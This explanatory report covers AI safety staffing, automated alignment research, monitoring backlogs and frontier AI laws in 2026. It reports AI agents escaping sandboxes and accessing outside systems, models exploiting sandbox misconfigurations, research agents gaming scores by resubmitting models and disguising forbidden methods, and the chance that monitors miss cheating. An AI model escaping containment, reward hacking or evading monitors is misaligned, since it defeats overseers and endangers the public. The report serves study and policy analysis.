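Anthropic announced a second reassignment of staff on 30 November, in Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The company had already moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running trained models), to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. More than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders, were now following, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

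Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next major model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It said no incident had prompted the delay. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it judges that it has not made enough progress on safety.

The delay was Anthropic's choice. It had committed to pausing training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them, but Axios notes that it weakened that commitment in February 2026. Amodei called six weeks substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

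Most of the known moves in the first reassignment, in April, were from product teams, whereas the first people to move in the second came mainly from teams that train and run models. They are likely to understand a strange training result better than a product engineer would, and they are easier to spare while pretraining is on hold. Keeping them on safety work will be harder when pretraining restarts and their old teams want them back.

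A second effort within eight months suggests that the first did not permanently solve Anthropic's staffing problem. The first may still have succeeded, since Anthropic's models had become more capable in the meantime and the company had raised the standard it wanted to meet before training the next generation.

Some of the improvements last without the people who made them. A computing cluster that blocks outbound traffic by default will keep doing so after the engineer who changed the setting returns to product work. But new environments to review and alerts to investigate arrive every week, so a developer that staffs this work with borrowed people will be short of staff again when they leave.

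Even repairs may become a permanent job. Mathur reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. As AI models get better at finding flaws, engineers will have more of them to fix, and new software can add others. An emergency effort should therefore be judged by how much work remains six months later and how many permanent staff are available to do it.

### Can product engineers replace specialists?

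Product engineers can do a lot of security work if a specialist has already identified the problem and someone can test the repair. Removing an unnecessary password or repairing a broken training task usually meets both conditions. The best example is Anthropic's use of environment owners, who worked on systems they knew and whose results were checked in a separate review.

Product engineers reassigned to safety work are less likely to recognise a danger that nobody has described. In early July, OpenAI's responders secured and then rebuilt a damaged server, but the leaders of the response did not understand the significance of the messages agents had left on it. The company already had specialists in security and in model behaviour but failed to bring them together, so adding 50 product engineers to the repair would probably not have helped.

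Untrained staff also take up specialists' time. If each of the 150 engineers had needed two hours of advice a week, they would have used 300 hours, the full working week of seven or eight specialists. This time is well spent if the newcomers stay long enough to work independently, which is a reason to avoid very short reassignments. Anthropic did not report how much supervision its engineers needed or how often someone had to redo their repairs, so readers cannot tell from its account how well the engineers replaced specialists.

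Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (2026) advises organisations to decide in advance who can authorise emergency changes, such as taking a service offline, and how quickly. It also recommends rehearsing five incidents in the same week, because AI could help attackers exploit several flaws at once. Engineers who have practised a defined job would be more useful in an emergency because they wouldn't first have to ask what to do.

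### Would a rival help?

In its Charter, a statement of principles, OpenAI promises to stop competing with another project and start assisting it if that project shares OpenAI's values, takes safety seriously and comes close to building AGI first. In principle, this could make thousands more people available for a rival's safety work.

The clause would be hard to use in an emergency like those of 2026. It is triggered by a rival's progress towards AGI, not by a rival's trouble controlling a model. OpenAI would also have to decide that the other company was close enough to AGI and careful enough to deserve help, when admitting either could lose it customers. The rival would then have to let OpenAI's employees see its models and training methods. Developers already negotiate hard over what a few outside evaluators may see, and giving a competitor's engineers access would be a much greater commercial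 risk.

Sharing a model's work is easier than sharing staff. In the same month as its first reassignment, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, an urgent effort to use Claude Mythos Preview's hacking abilities for defence. Anthropic expected similarly capable models to become widely available soon, and wanted defenders to find and fix flaws before attackers could use such models to exploit them. Other developers can benefit from repairs to software they use, even if they never work with Anthropic directly.

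Finding flaws quickly creates more work for the people who repair them. Anthropic advises security teams to prepare for about ten times as many findings and to have a person verify each report before sending it to the software's maintainers. Many open-source maintainers have begun to ignore reports that look AI-generated because they receive so many poor ones. A project like Glasswing can therefore reduce the labour needed to find flaws while requiring more engineers elsewhere, including people who never agreed to join an emergency effort.

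Rivals have also helped each other by publishing what went wrong. OpenAI's disclosure that its models had escaped a sandbox prompted the July investigation in which Anthropic found its own incidents. Anthropic later used details from OpenAI's account to build simulated tests for its own models. No engineer had to change employer for this, and OpenAI did not have to decide whether Anthropic deserved its help. According to Mowshowitz, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a joint safety standards body by early 2027, which could let them exchange such findings more regularly.

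## How much safety work is done by AI systems?

No developer appears to have published what share of its safety work is done by AI models. A developer short of staff can give some of the work to models, but people still make most of the decisions.

The nearest measurement, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), covers AI research in general. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, METR found that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Researchers remained in control and used models mainly as assistants. Staff with access to the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, but that figure comes from informal polls and interviews. Outsiders can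 check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### What models do and what people decide

Software can now handle most steps of a red-teaming exercise. Microsoft's PyRIT, described in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), writes prompts, runs attacks and scores the replies. In March 2026 Anthropic published a method that searches for categories of question that reliably make a model violate its intended character. People still choose which harms matter. One red-teamer told Ren and colleagues that experts have to write the first examples and principles whenever a tool is used in a new field, because the tool has nothing to learn from yet. People also judge replies whose effect depends on the reader, such as a chatbot's answer to someone who has just lost a relative.

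Models also read transcripts. After the July incidents, Anthropic ran automated monitors over its recent internal evaluations. The monitors found no case of a model breaking out of the company's own sandbox software, but they did find configuration mistakes that models had made use of. Staff then had to work out what each mistake had allowed and correct it. Anthropic's monitors also review training environments, and people decide whether each warning is right.

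Some AI agents run experiments and propose fixes. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that reduces failures such as political bias with minimal human intervention. But someone has to decide what counts as a failure and how to measure it. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) expects agents to be able to run experiments well before they can design good benchmarks, and he says designing them is often the hardest part of the research.

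People also decide what the results mean. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a UK AISI paper, lists some of the judgements that humans make at this early stage of automation: whether a result will hold outside the experiment, whether a model has improved or merely learned to score well, and whether all the evidence together is good enough.

### Ten failures and 28 researchers

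*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested how well AI agents can repair models when people have already chosen the measurements. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and worked on ten alignment failures. A later version has a more cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*.

| Failure | What the model does wrong |
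|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request disguised by a trick |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in material it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or secret actions to gain an unnecessary advantage |
| Deception | Says something it "knows" to be false when under pressure |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support |
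| Social bias | Changes what it writes according to a person's demographic group |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information inappropriately |
| Reward hacking | Exploits the scoring instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know |

Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper on it. After a separate monitor approved the code, the agent trained a small model for about 30 minutes and sent it to an evaluator for scoring. The agents could build on each other's results, but they could not train on the test questions or copy the behaviour of a stronger model.

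The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

If a model's score rose from 60% to 90%, for example, the method closed three-quarters of the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues combined three to five benchmarks for each failure using a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and takes a root. An agent therefore had to improve the score on every benchmark to get any credit. Invented scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 would have an ordinary average of 0.6 but a geometric mean of 0.

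Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. They also improved results for all ten failures on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas, with up to eight hours for each. Their ideas covered seven of the ten failures, including deception, jailbreaks, sycophancy and power seeking. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

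### Why this was not a fair contest

Anthropic does not treat the result as a direct comparison between the agents and the researchers because the researchers had to submit their ideas without testing them. The agents could try a method, see its score and try again, and their reported result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Even if all the methods had been equally good, random variation would have made the highest score better than a typical one.

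The size of the agents' lead also depends on which human score is used. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while six researchers averaged 20%. But it also says the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal, which must therefore have closed roughly two-thirds of the gap. Both methods used the same central idea of training the model to give its own honest answers even under pressure. Much of the agents' advantage may have come from refining that idea through repeated tests, which the researchers were not allowed to do.

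On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check for damage to the model's other abilities. A researcher who saw a score of zero after half an hour would presumably have changed something. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that researchers at leading developers might have produced stronger ideas with more time and better incentives.

The study better supports dividing the work between people and agents. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find. Agents are much cheaper, at about $4 an hour each in model use, compared with the $150 an hour the researchers earned. At those rates, a full 48-hour run by five agents costs $960, excluding the training chips and other models, while one idea that takes a researcher eight hours costs $1,200.

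Thirty agent runs that began with a human researcher's idea did about as well as 30 that did not. But all the agents had read the same published research, so the experiment does not show that they could manage without human ideas altogether.

### What the benchmarks could miss

People had chosen the benchmarks and checked them by hand, reading about 25 questions and 25 model responses for each one. This preparation was essential to the result, because a repair that appears to work on one benchmark can fail on similar ones. When a team of agents optimised for only one prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. The same method closed 2.0% of the gap on a second prompt-injection benchmark and widened it by 11.9% on a third.

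The repairs also reduced the ability to follow precise instructions in all ten main runs, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five of them. The methods still passed because the test was too small to reliably detect drops of less than about 11 to 13 points. A product team might well reject a repair that caused a drop this large.

A monitor detected cheating by agents in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), a count that excludes any cheating it missed. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. Others imitated a benchmark's format in their training data, disguised a forbidden method, or did both. None of the detected cheating produced a method that the study reported as its best.

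In a further test, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 tried to repair an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours it had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. This is impressive for a method that used only about 2,400 training examples. But the agent had optimised for the same simulated conversations that were used to calculate the score, so the comparison probably overstates its performance. The test also covered only the ten failures, whereas Anthropic's normal training has to prevent many others.

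### Why faster review can create a backlog

Anthropic uses models to help review its training environments, but a person must make decisions about their output. The company has been building tools to detect cheating in training since Claude Sonnet 3.7, when it noticed the model's tendency to cheat only late in training. The tools grew from a few classifiers into an automated review of every environment, before and during training. By spring 2026, the system still could not keep up with the number of new environments.

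The following example uses invented numbers. A developer expands its automated review from 400 environments a week to 1,000. The monitor flags 10% of the environments both before and after the expansion, and four reviewers can each judge 15 flags a week.

| Invented example | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Environments checked each week | 400 | 1,000 |
| Flags each week | 40 | 100 |
| Flags that reviewers can judge each week | 60 | 60 |
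| Flags added to the backlog each week | 0 | 40 |
| Backlog after ten weeks | 0 | 400 |

The developer now checks two and a half times as many environments, but after ten weeks its reviewers have a backlog of almost seven weeks. A freeze on new environments, like the one Anthropic imposed in April, would let them catch up. The backlog would grow again afterwards unless the developer hired three more reviewers or reduced the number of flags.

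A more accurate monitor would help, but might not be enough. Suppose half of the 100 weekly flags are correct. Halving the false alarms would still leave 75, and reviewers can judge only 60. They could judge all 100 by spending 40% less time on each, but would probably make more mistakes. If they wrongly dismissed one in ten of the correct flags, five flawed environments would return to training every week.

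Anthropic's reviewers dismissed some correct flags, but the company does not say why. Reviewers may have been rushed, or seen so many false alarms that they stopped expecting real problems. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and working with the environments' owners to make the monitors more accurate. Stricter criteria should prevent some mistakes but could slow each decision.

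### Can automation spare people the worst tasks?

Automated red-teaming is attractive partly because people would see harmful material less often. Zhang, Suh and colleagues (2025) note in *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* that writing attack prompts can be repetitive as well as distressing. Automation could spare people some of the psychological strain that Pendse and colleagues describe.

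Chen and colleagues (2026) showed that models can already do both parts of the job that Anthropic gave crowdworkers in 2022. In their simulated conversations, one copy of Claude invented situations to provoke bad behaviour and another rated the replies, so no person had to play the attacker or read every reply. They did not examine whether this improved anyone's working life, and people may still have to read the cases that are hardest for a model to judge, which could be the most disturbing ones.

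Automation can also give researchers time for other work. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues), which describes an earlier experiment at Anthropic, says the field has far more promising directions than people to pursue them. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) suggests giving agents the tasks that have a clear numerical score, so that people can design new measurements and study how models might cause harm.

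Zhang and colleagues worry that developers will use automation to cut costs instead of improving red-teamers' jobs. They point to social media companies, which automated content moderation while expecting the remaining moderators to work faster. Tools that wrongly flag harmless posts, for example about LGBTQ+ issues, can give moderators more to read. The researchers prefer tools that leave red-teamers in charge, such as software that generates more prompts from an expert's examples or turns realistic violent images into drawings.

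### When the checker makes the same mistake

A developer short of reviewers could use another model to judge the flags. This would clear the backlog, but the second model might miss the same faults as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models as judges of other models' answers. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves because they marked wrong answers as correct when they would have given the same answers. Some judges especially overrated models from their own developer.

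Better models may not solve this problem. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models made more similar mistakes as they became more capable. A stronger judge would make fewer mistakes overall, but the model under review could share a larger proportion of them.

Bowkis and colleagues extend the argument to whole research programmes. Suppose an agent writes ten papers, each giving some evidence that the next model is safe. If all ten rely on the same mistaken assumption, they could be wrong together, so they are less reassuring than ten independent results would be. Training on human approval could make such errors harder to find, because it favours mistakes that reviewers do not notice. Reviewers would also have more papers to read and less time for each.

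In the study by Chen and colleagues, Opus 4.8 proposed the repairs, approved the code and checked the records for cheating. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that most of the cheating was caught, because Opus 4.8's reasoning still tends to reveal attempts to cheat, but it warns that future models' reasoning might not. On the broader concern about relying on the model, Chen and colleagues point out that fixed benchmarks decided whether a repair worked. This is a good defence for the ten failures they studied, but a weaker one for a new kind of failure, because somebody would first have to notice it and build a benchmark.

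*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* recommends checking each judge against known correct answers, separately for every model it assesses. For training environments, people would have to examine a sample of the environments the monitor had passed as well as those it had flagged. This work would probably fall to the reviewers who could not keep up with the flags.

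## Which safety work is voluntary, and which is required?

The European Union and three American states have passed laws requiring the largest developers to assess risks, publish safety policies and report serious incidents. None of these laws sets a minimum number of safety staff, and no law requires a developer to hire enough reviewers to keep up with its monitors' warnings, so companies mostly decide for themselves how many people to assign to the work.

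### What four laws require of companies

The EU's AI Act has its strictest rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses such a risk. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules took effect on 2 August 2025 and the European Commission could enforce them a year later. Most of the practical detail comes from the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which sets out ten commitments on safety and security. Signing the code is optional and does not prove compliance with the Act, and companies that don't sign can show compliance in another way. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, but it must still comply with the Act.

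California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first American law on the safety of the most advanced models, and a milder successor to a bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Before passing SB 53, legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, reduced the duties of developers earning less than $500 million, and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

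New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the Illinois law largely follows the other two state laws but adds a yearly outside audit. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) compares the states' deadlines for reporting incidents, and the software vendor Carahsoft lists the Illinois penalties.

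| | EU AI Act and code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; audits from January 2028 |
| Threshold | Presumed above 10^25 training operations | Above 10^26 operations; full duties above $500 million revenue | Similar to California | Similar to California |
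| Testing | Evaluate risks before release | Assess catastrophic risks and publish a summary | Similar to California | Similar to California |
| Staffing | Code: "appropriate" resources and qualified evaluators | No set level | No set level | No set level |
| Outside checks | Code: independent evaluators, with exceptions | None required | None required | Yearly audit |
| Incident reports | Code: within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
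| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Source | Samwald and colleagues; AI Act, Article 101 | California State Assembly; Skadden; SB 53 | Skadden; RAISE Act | Skadden; Latham & Watkins; Carahsoft |

The American penalties are small for companies of this size. Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's computing spending in the third quarter of 2026 works out to about $1 million every 13 minutes. An EU fine could be much larger, up to €1.5 billion for a developer with a turnover of €50 billion.

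The reporting deadlines would not necessarily help the victim of an incident, because companies report to the EU's AI Office, which enforces these rules. Under the code, a company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that its model was involved. OpenAI's security team had recorded its agent's access to the Australian Medicare portal by 12 August. If that access counted as a serious breach, OpenAI would have had to report it to the AI Office by 17 August, more than three weeks before it told the Australian government.

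Californian developers report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. SB 53 (California Legislature, *Artificial intelligence models*) exempts these reports from public records requests, so outsiders may never see them. Because of a late amendment on actual harm, a break-in that injures nobody may not be reportable.

### Does any law require named people or enough resources?

The EU code comes closest to a staffing requirement. It calls for companies to define who is responsible for severe risks at every level, from the board to the teams that do the work, and describes an arrangement that would be sufficient.

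| Responsibility | Who holds it in the code's model arrangement |
|---|---|
| Overseeing how the company manages risk | A board committee or an independent body |
| Managing the risks and responding to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products, and managers under them |
| Supporting and monitoring that work | At least one executive who does not run research or products, such as a chief risk officer |
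| Assuring the board that the system is adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help where appropriate |

A signatory has to describe in a safety framework how it allocates responsibility. It must give the AI Office an unredacted copy, but it does not have to publish anyone's name.

The third row would affect OpenAI, where the July 2026 reorganisation put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, who reports to the chief research officer. Both have research responsibilities, so neither fits the monitoring role. OpenAI would have to give the role to another executive or convince the AI Office that a different arrangement works equally well.

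The code also asks boards and senior executives to oversee whether the people responsible for risk get appropriate resources, including staff, money, information and computing power. "Appropriate" means suitable and necessary for the purpose, so a regulator could argue that resources were inadequate but would have no figure to check them against. OpenAI's old promise of 20% of its computing power for superalignment was more precise, although the company apparently never delivered it. Under the code, a regulator could probably show more easily that a board had never discussed resources than that it had allocated too little.

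The code is more specific about some jobs. Evaluation teams should combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk, shown for example by a PhD, three years' relevant work, or having developed a widely used evaluation method. They should also get enough time, which the code suggests is at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Companies should have a security team to watch for alerts and handle breaches. The code again sets no minimum size, so two people on call could satisfy the wording unless there were signs that they were too few.

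The state laws are even vaguer. LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, a summary of the Illinois bill, says a developer's published framework must address internal governance and the risks of using models inside the company. The developer decides which jobs that involves.

Regulators also need staff. The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU code called for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 to implement the Act as a whole. Their statement is reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that the office had 50 people working on AI governance. The chairs had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow the rules on systemic risk, and warned that hundreds of models might soon pass the computing threshold.

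### When must a company let outsiders check its work?

The EU code requires signatories to have independent outsiders evaluate a model as well as their own staff, unless the model is no riskier than an earlier one that has already been through the process, or the company looked early for qualified evaluators (for instance, through a public call lasting 20 business days) and found none. The second exception could matter a good deal, because few organisations can do this work and METR and Apollo Research are already busy.

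Under the code, an evaluator is independent only if it has no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. Accenture, which Anthropic named as an embedded evaluator, may not qualify because the two companies run a joint business group. A single fee would compromise a large firm's independence less than that of a small firm that relied on it.

Illinois requires an audit, which California and New York do not, and has detailed rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the auditor will check whether a company complies with the law's requirements for its safety framework. The auditor could spend most of the time on records and interviews, whereas a model evaluator tries to find out what a model can do.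 The company must publish a summary and a redacted report.

The embedded assessments at OpenAI and Anthropic go further than an Illinois audit in some ways, but both companies agreed to them voluntarily and could decline to repeat them.

### Voluntary promises

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A company that already follows the EU code would have much of this in place, but the promises are new for one that does not. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but it has no legal force, so no regulator can fine a company under it for failing to appoint an auditor.

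Companies can also rewrite their own policies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once committed it to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The version in force since 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company argued that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones set the pace, and the one that stopped can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models.

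Transformer's headline about the change, *The end of voluntary pauses*, was too strong, since Anthropic chose to delay pretraining in November. The main objection to the change is that a promise to pause is most useful when a rival is close behind, because that is when a company is most tempted to continue. If leading American developers are as close together as Dario Amodei says, Anthropic could seldom be sure of a significant lead.

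A voluntary promise can become legally binding. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and they can be penalized if they don't. Because companies write their own frameworks, a cautious legal department has a reason to promise little. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53, so it can announce ambitious goals in its Responsible Scaling Policy without automatically making them enforceable.

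A promise outside the framework could still cause legal trouble if it misled people. SB 53 prohibits false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though the amendments exempted statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. California is now making a broader argument about OpenAI's promises under older laws.

### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group on 16 November 2026 over July's Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that his office accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it said, OpenAI had tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

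Bonta also alleges that OpenAI's assurances about safety were deceptive. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), his office says that OpenAI told the public it ran its experimental tests under strict controls and constant oversight, while it missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. The office also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) adds that the state's suit accuses the company of stonewalling its investigations. No court has ruled on these allegations.

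OpenAI denies that it has been secretive. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major developer had identified. He pointed to OpenAI's detailed technical report and stronger safeguards, as well as the independent report, and said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

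The reported legal grounds are public nuisance and unfair competition, which are much older than SB 53 and not specific to AI. They may suit the state better because SB 53 limits penalties and defines incidents narrowly. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct he objects to. If he wins, a court could decide how closely someone must supervise a model test, which SB 53 leaves to the developer.

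### Could Congress override the state laws?

Two federal proposals would replace some of the state duties. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (June 2026) reported on a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, who introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and one clause would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

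On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would change that clause to let state laws stronger than the federal one survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not released the full text by the end of the month. The change matters most in Illinois, because the original clause might have cancelled the state's audits before the first ones were due in 2028.

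The other proposal is a private draft that Anthropic shared with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that it would require the largest developers to test their models, protect whistleblowers and submit to regular reviews by registered outside evaluators. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report certain imminent risks to the Department of Commerce. Only the department could ask a judge to block a model, and only over a near-term danger of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The draft would also override some state laws on the same subjects, so Anthropic would accept compulsory outside review in return for more uniform rules.

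*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported on 2 December that there was still no comprehensive federal AI law. At the event it covered, Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, argued that companies need one standard in all 50 states. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, opposed suspending state powers for three years, calling that period "a lifetime in AI".

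Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Unpassed bills lapse when the new Congress begins in January, so the FRONTIER Act's sponsors would have to reintroduce it. The state duties remain in force for now. An executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, but *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) points out that none of the main attempts to override those laws has been a statute.

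### Can an employee refuse safety work?

Safety work is part of the job for most employees who do it. Some applied for it, while others had been hired to do something else, including many of the engineers Anthropic moved to safety work in April. Anthropic has not said whether any of those engineers could decline the move.

Most American employees work "at will", so either side can end the job at almost any time. A company can generally dismiss someone who refuses a lawful assignment, including reading distressing material. In practice, an experienced engineer may have more say than this suggests, because a manager who insists could lose them to a competitor, but a junior red-teamer has less bargaining power.

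California protects employees who refuse to take part in breaking the law. Suppose a manager tells an engineer to switch off a monitor so that a training run can finish. If the company's SB 53 framework requires that monitor, the engineer could argue that obeying would break the law. Refusing is much riskier if the monitor appears only in a voluntary policy. An engineer who refuses to work on a launch only because they think it is reckless also has weaker protection.

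Contractors and crowdworkers can refuse work more easily than employees can, though they lose the pay, and unpaid volunteers can stop whenever they like. Employees also volunteer, for example by reporting a fault in another team's system. This depends on goodwill, which a company has no right to expect if it assigns nobody to look for such faults.

### What whistleblower law protects

SB 53 added a whistleblower chapter to California's Labor Code, beginning at section 1107 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*). It protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53, to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, and the company may not retaliate or use a contract to stop them.

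Whether this chapter protects someone depends on whether they count as safety staff. An alignment researcher who evaluates dangerous capabilities probably does. A product engineer who spends two months repairing access controls might count during those months but not afterwards, and a salesperson who happens to find a hidden incident report almost certainly does not. California's general whistleblower law covers all three if they report a suspected crime or other violation, but it may not cover reports of a serious danger that breaks no law.

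The legislature removed contractors from SB 53's whistleblower protections before passing the bill, although vendors and contracted experts do much of the testing. The EU code is broader. One of its examples of a healthy risk culture is a company not retaliating against anyone who gives the authorities information they gained by working for it, which would include a contracted red-teamer. But this is an example in a voluntary code, and the chairs who drafted the code said legal gaps remained and wanted the AI Office to open its own channel for anonymous reports.

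The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes Illinois's whistleblower protections as stronger than California's. Large developers in Illinois must run an anonymous internal reporting process, give monthly updates to the person who reported a concern, and send quarterly summaries to officers and directors. Employees can also call the attorney general's Workplace Rights Hotline. New York's AI law has no whistleblower provisions, so staff must rely on the state's general employment law.

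All these protections depend on who receives the information. California's list of recipients does not include journalists, rival companies or independent research groups. An employee who takes a concern to an outside safety organisation could fall outside SB 53's protection even if the concern is justified. OpenAI alleged that the three researchers it dismissed had taken a concern to such an organisation.

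## What incentives decide who does safety work, and how much?

A developer pays the full cost of its safety research, but rivals, customers and the public share the benefit, so each developer has a reason to let someone else do the work. Economists call this a public-good problem. It helps explain why a company might do too little safety research even if its leaders think it is worthwhile.

### When does safety work pay?

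Let c be the cost of an hour of safety work, B its total benefit to society, and φ the share of that benefit that the developer receives. Society gains if B > c. A purely self-interested developer will fund the hour only if φB > c.

Suppose that c = 1, B = 5 and φ = 0.1. The hour of work gives society a net gain of 4, but the developer would spend 1 to get 0.5, so it doesn't do the work. It would do so only if it received more than a fifth of the benefit.

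Even a selfish developer would do some safety work, because the first few hours may prevent very damaging failures. Suppose an hour of work costs 1 and the developer receives a tenth of the benefit to society. An hour worth 20 to society then returns 2 to the developer. Further hours become less valuable as the developer fixes the obvious problems. It will stop when another hour is worth less than 10 to society, although society would want it to continue until the value fell to 1.

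Now suppose that an hour spent protecting company secrets has a total benefit of only 2, but the developer receives 90% of it. The developer gets back 1.8 for a cost of 1, so it funds the work, even though society's net gain is a quarter of what the neglected research would have produced. Developers are therefore likely to staff work with private returns more readily than research that benefits everyone.

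Some events fit this prediction. In 2026, Anthropic temporarily reassigned roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, which all protect its business. OpenAI's Superalignment team, whose findings could have helped every developer, reportedly never got the computing power it was promised. But both events have other possible explanations. Product engineers are better prepared to secure a server than to design an alignment experiment, and managers find it easy to postpone long-term research regardless of who benefits.

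A proper test would need monthly records of the hours and computing power each developer uses for each kind of work, and of what it cuts first when resources are short. Someone would have to classify the work by who benefits before seeing the staffing figures. Comparing team sizes would not be enough, because a larger team may be doing more valuable work. The best evidence would come from a change in φ alone. For example, if a court made developers pay for damage by escaped agents, containment would become more profitable without becoming more useful to society. If the theory is right, developers would then move people into containment faster than into other safety work.

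### The race to be first

Competition can make the problem worse. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise succeeds.

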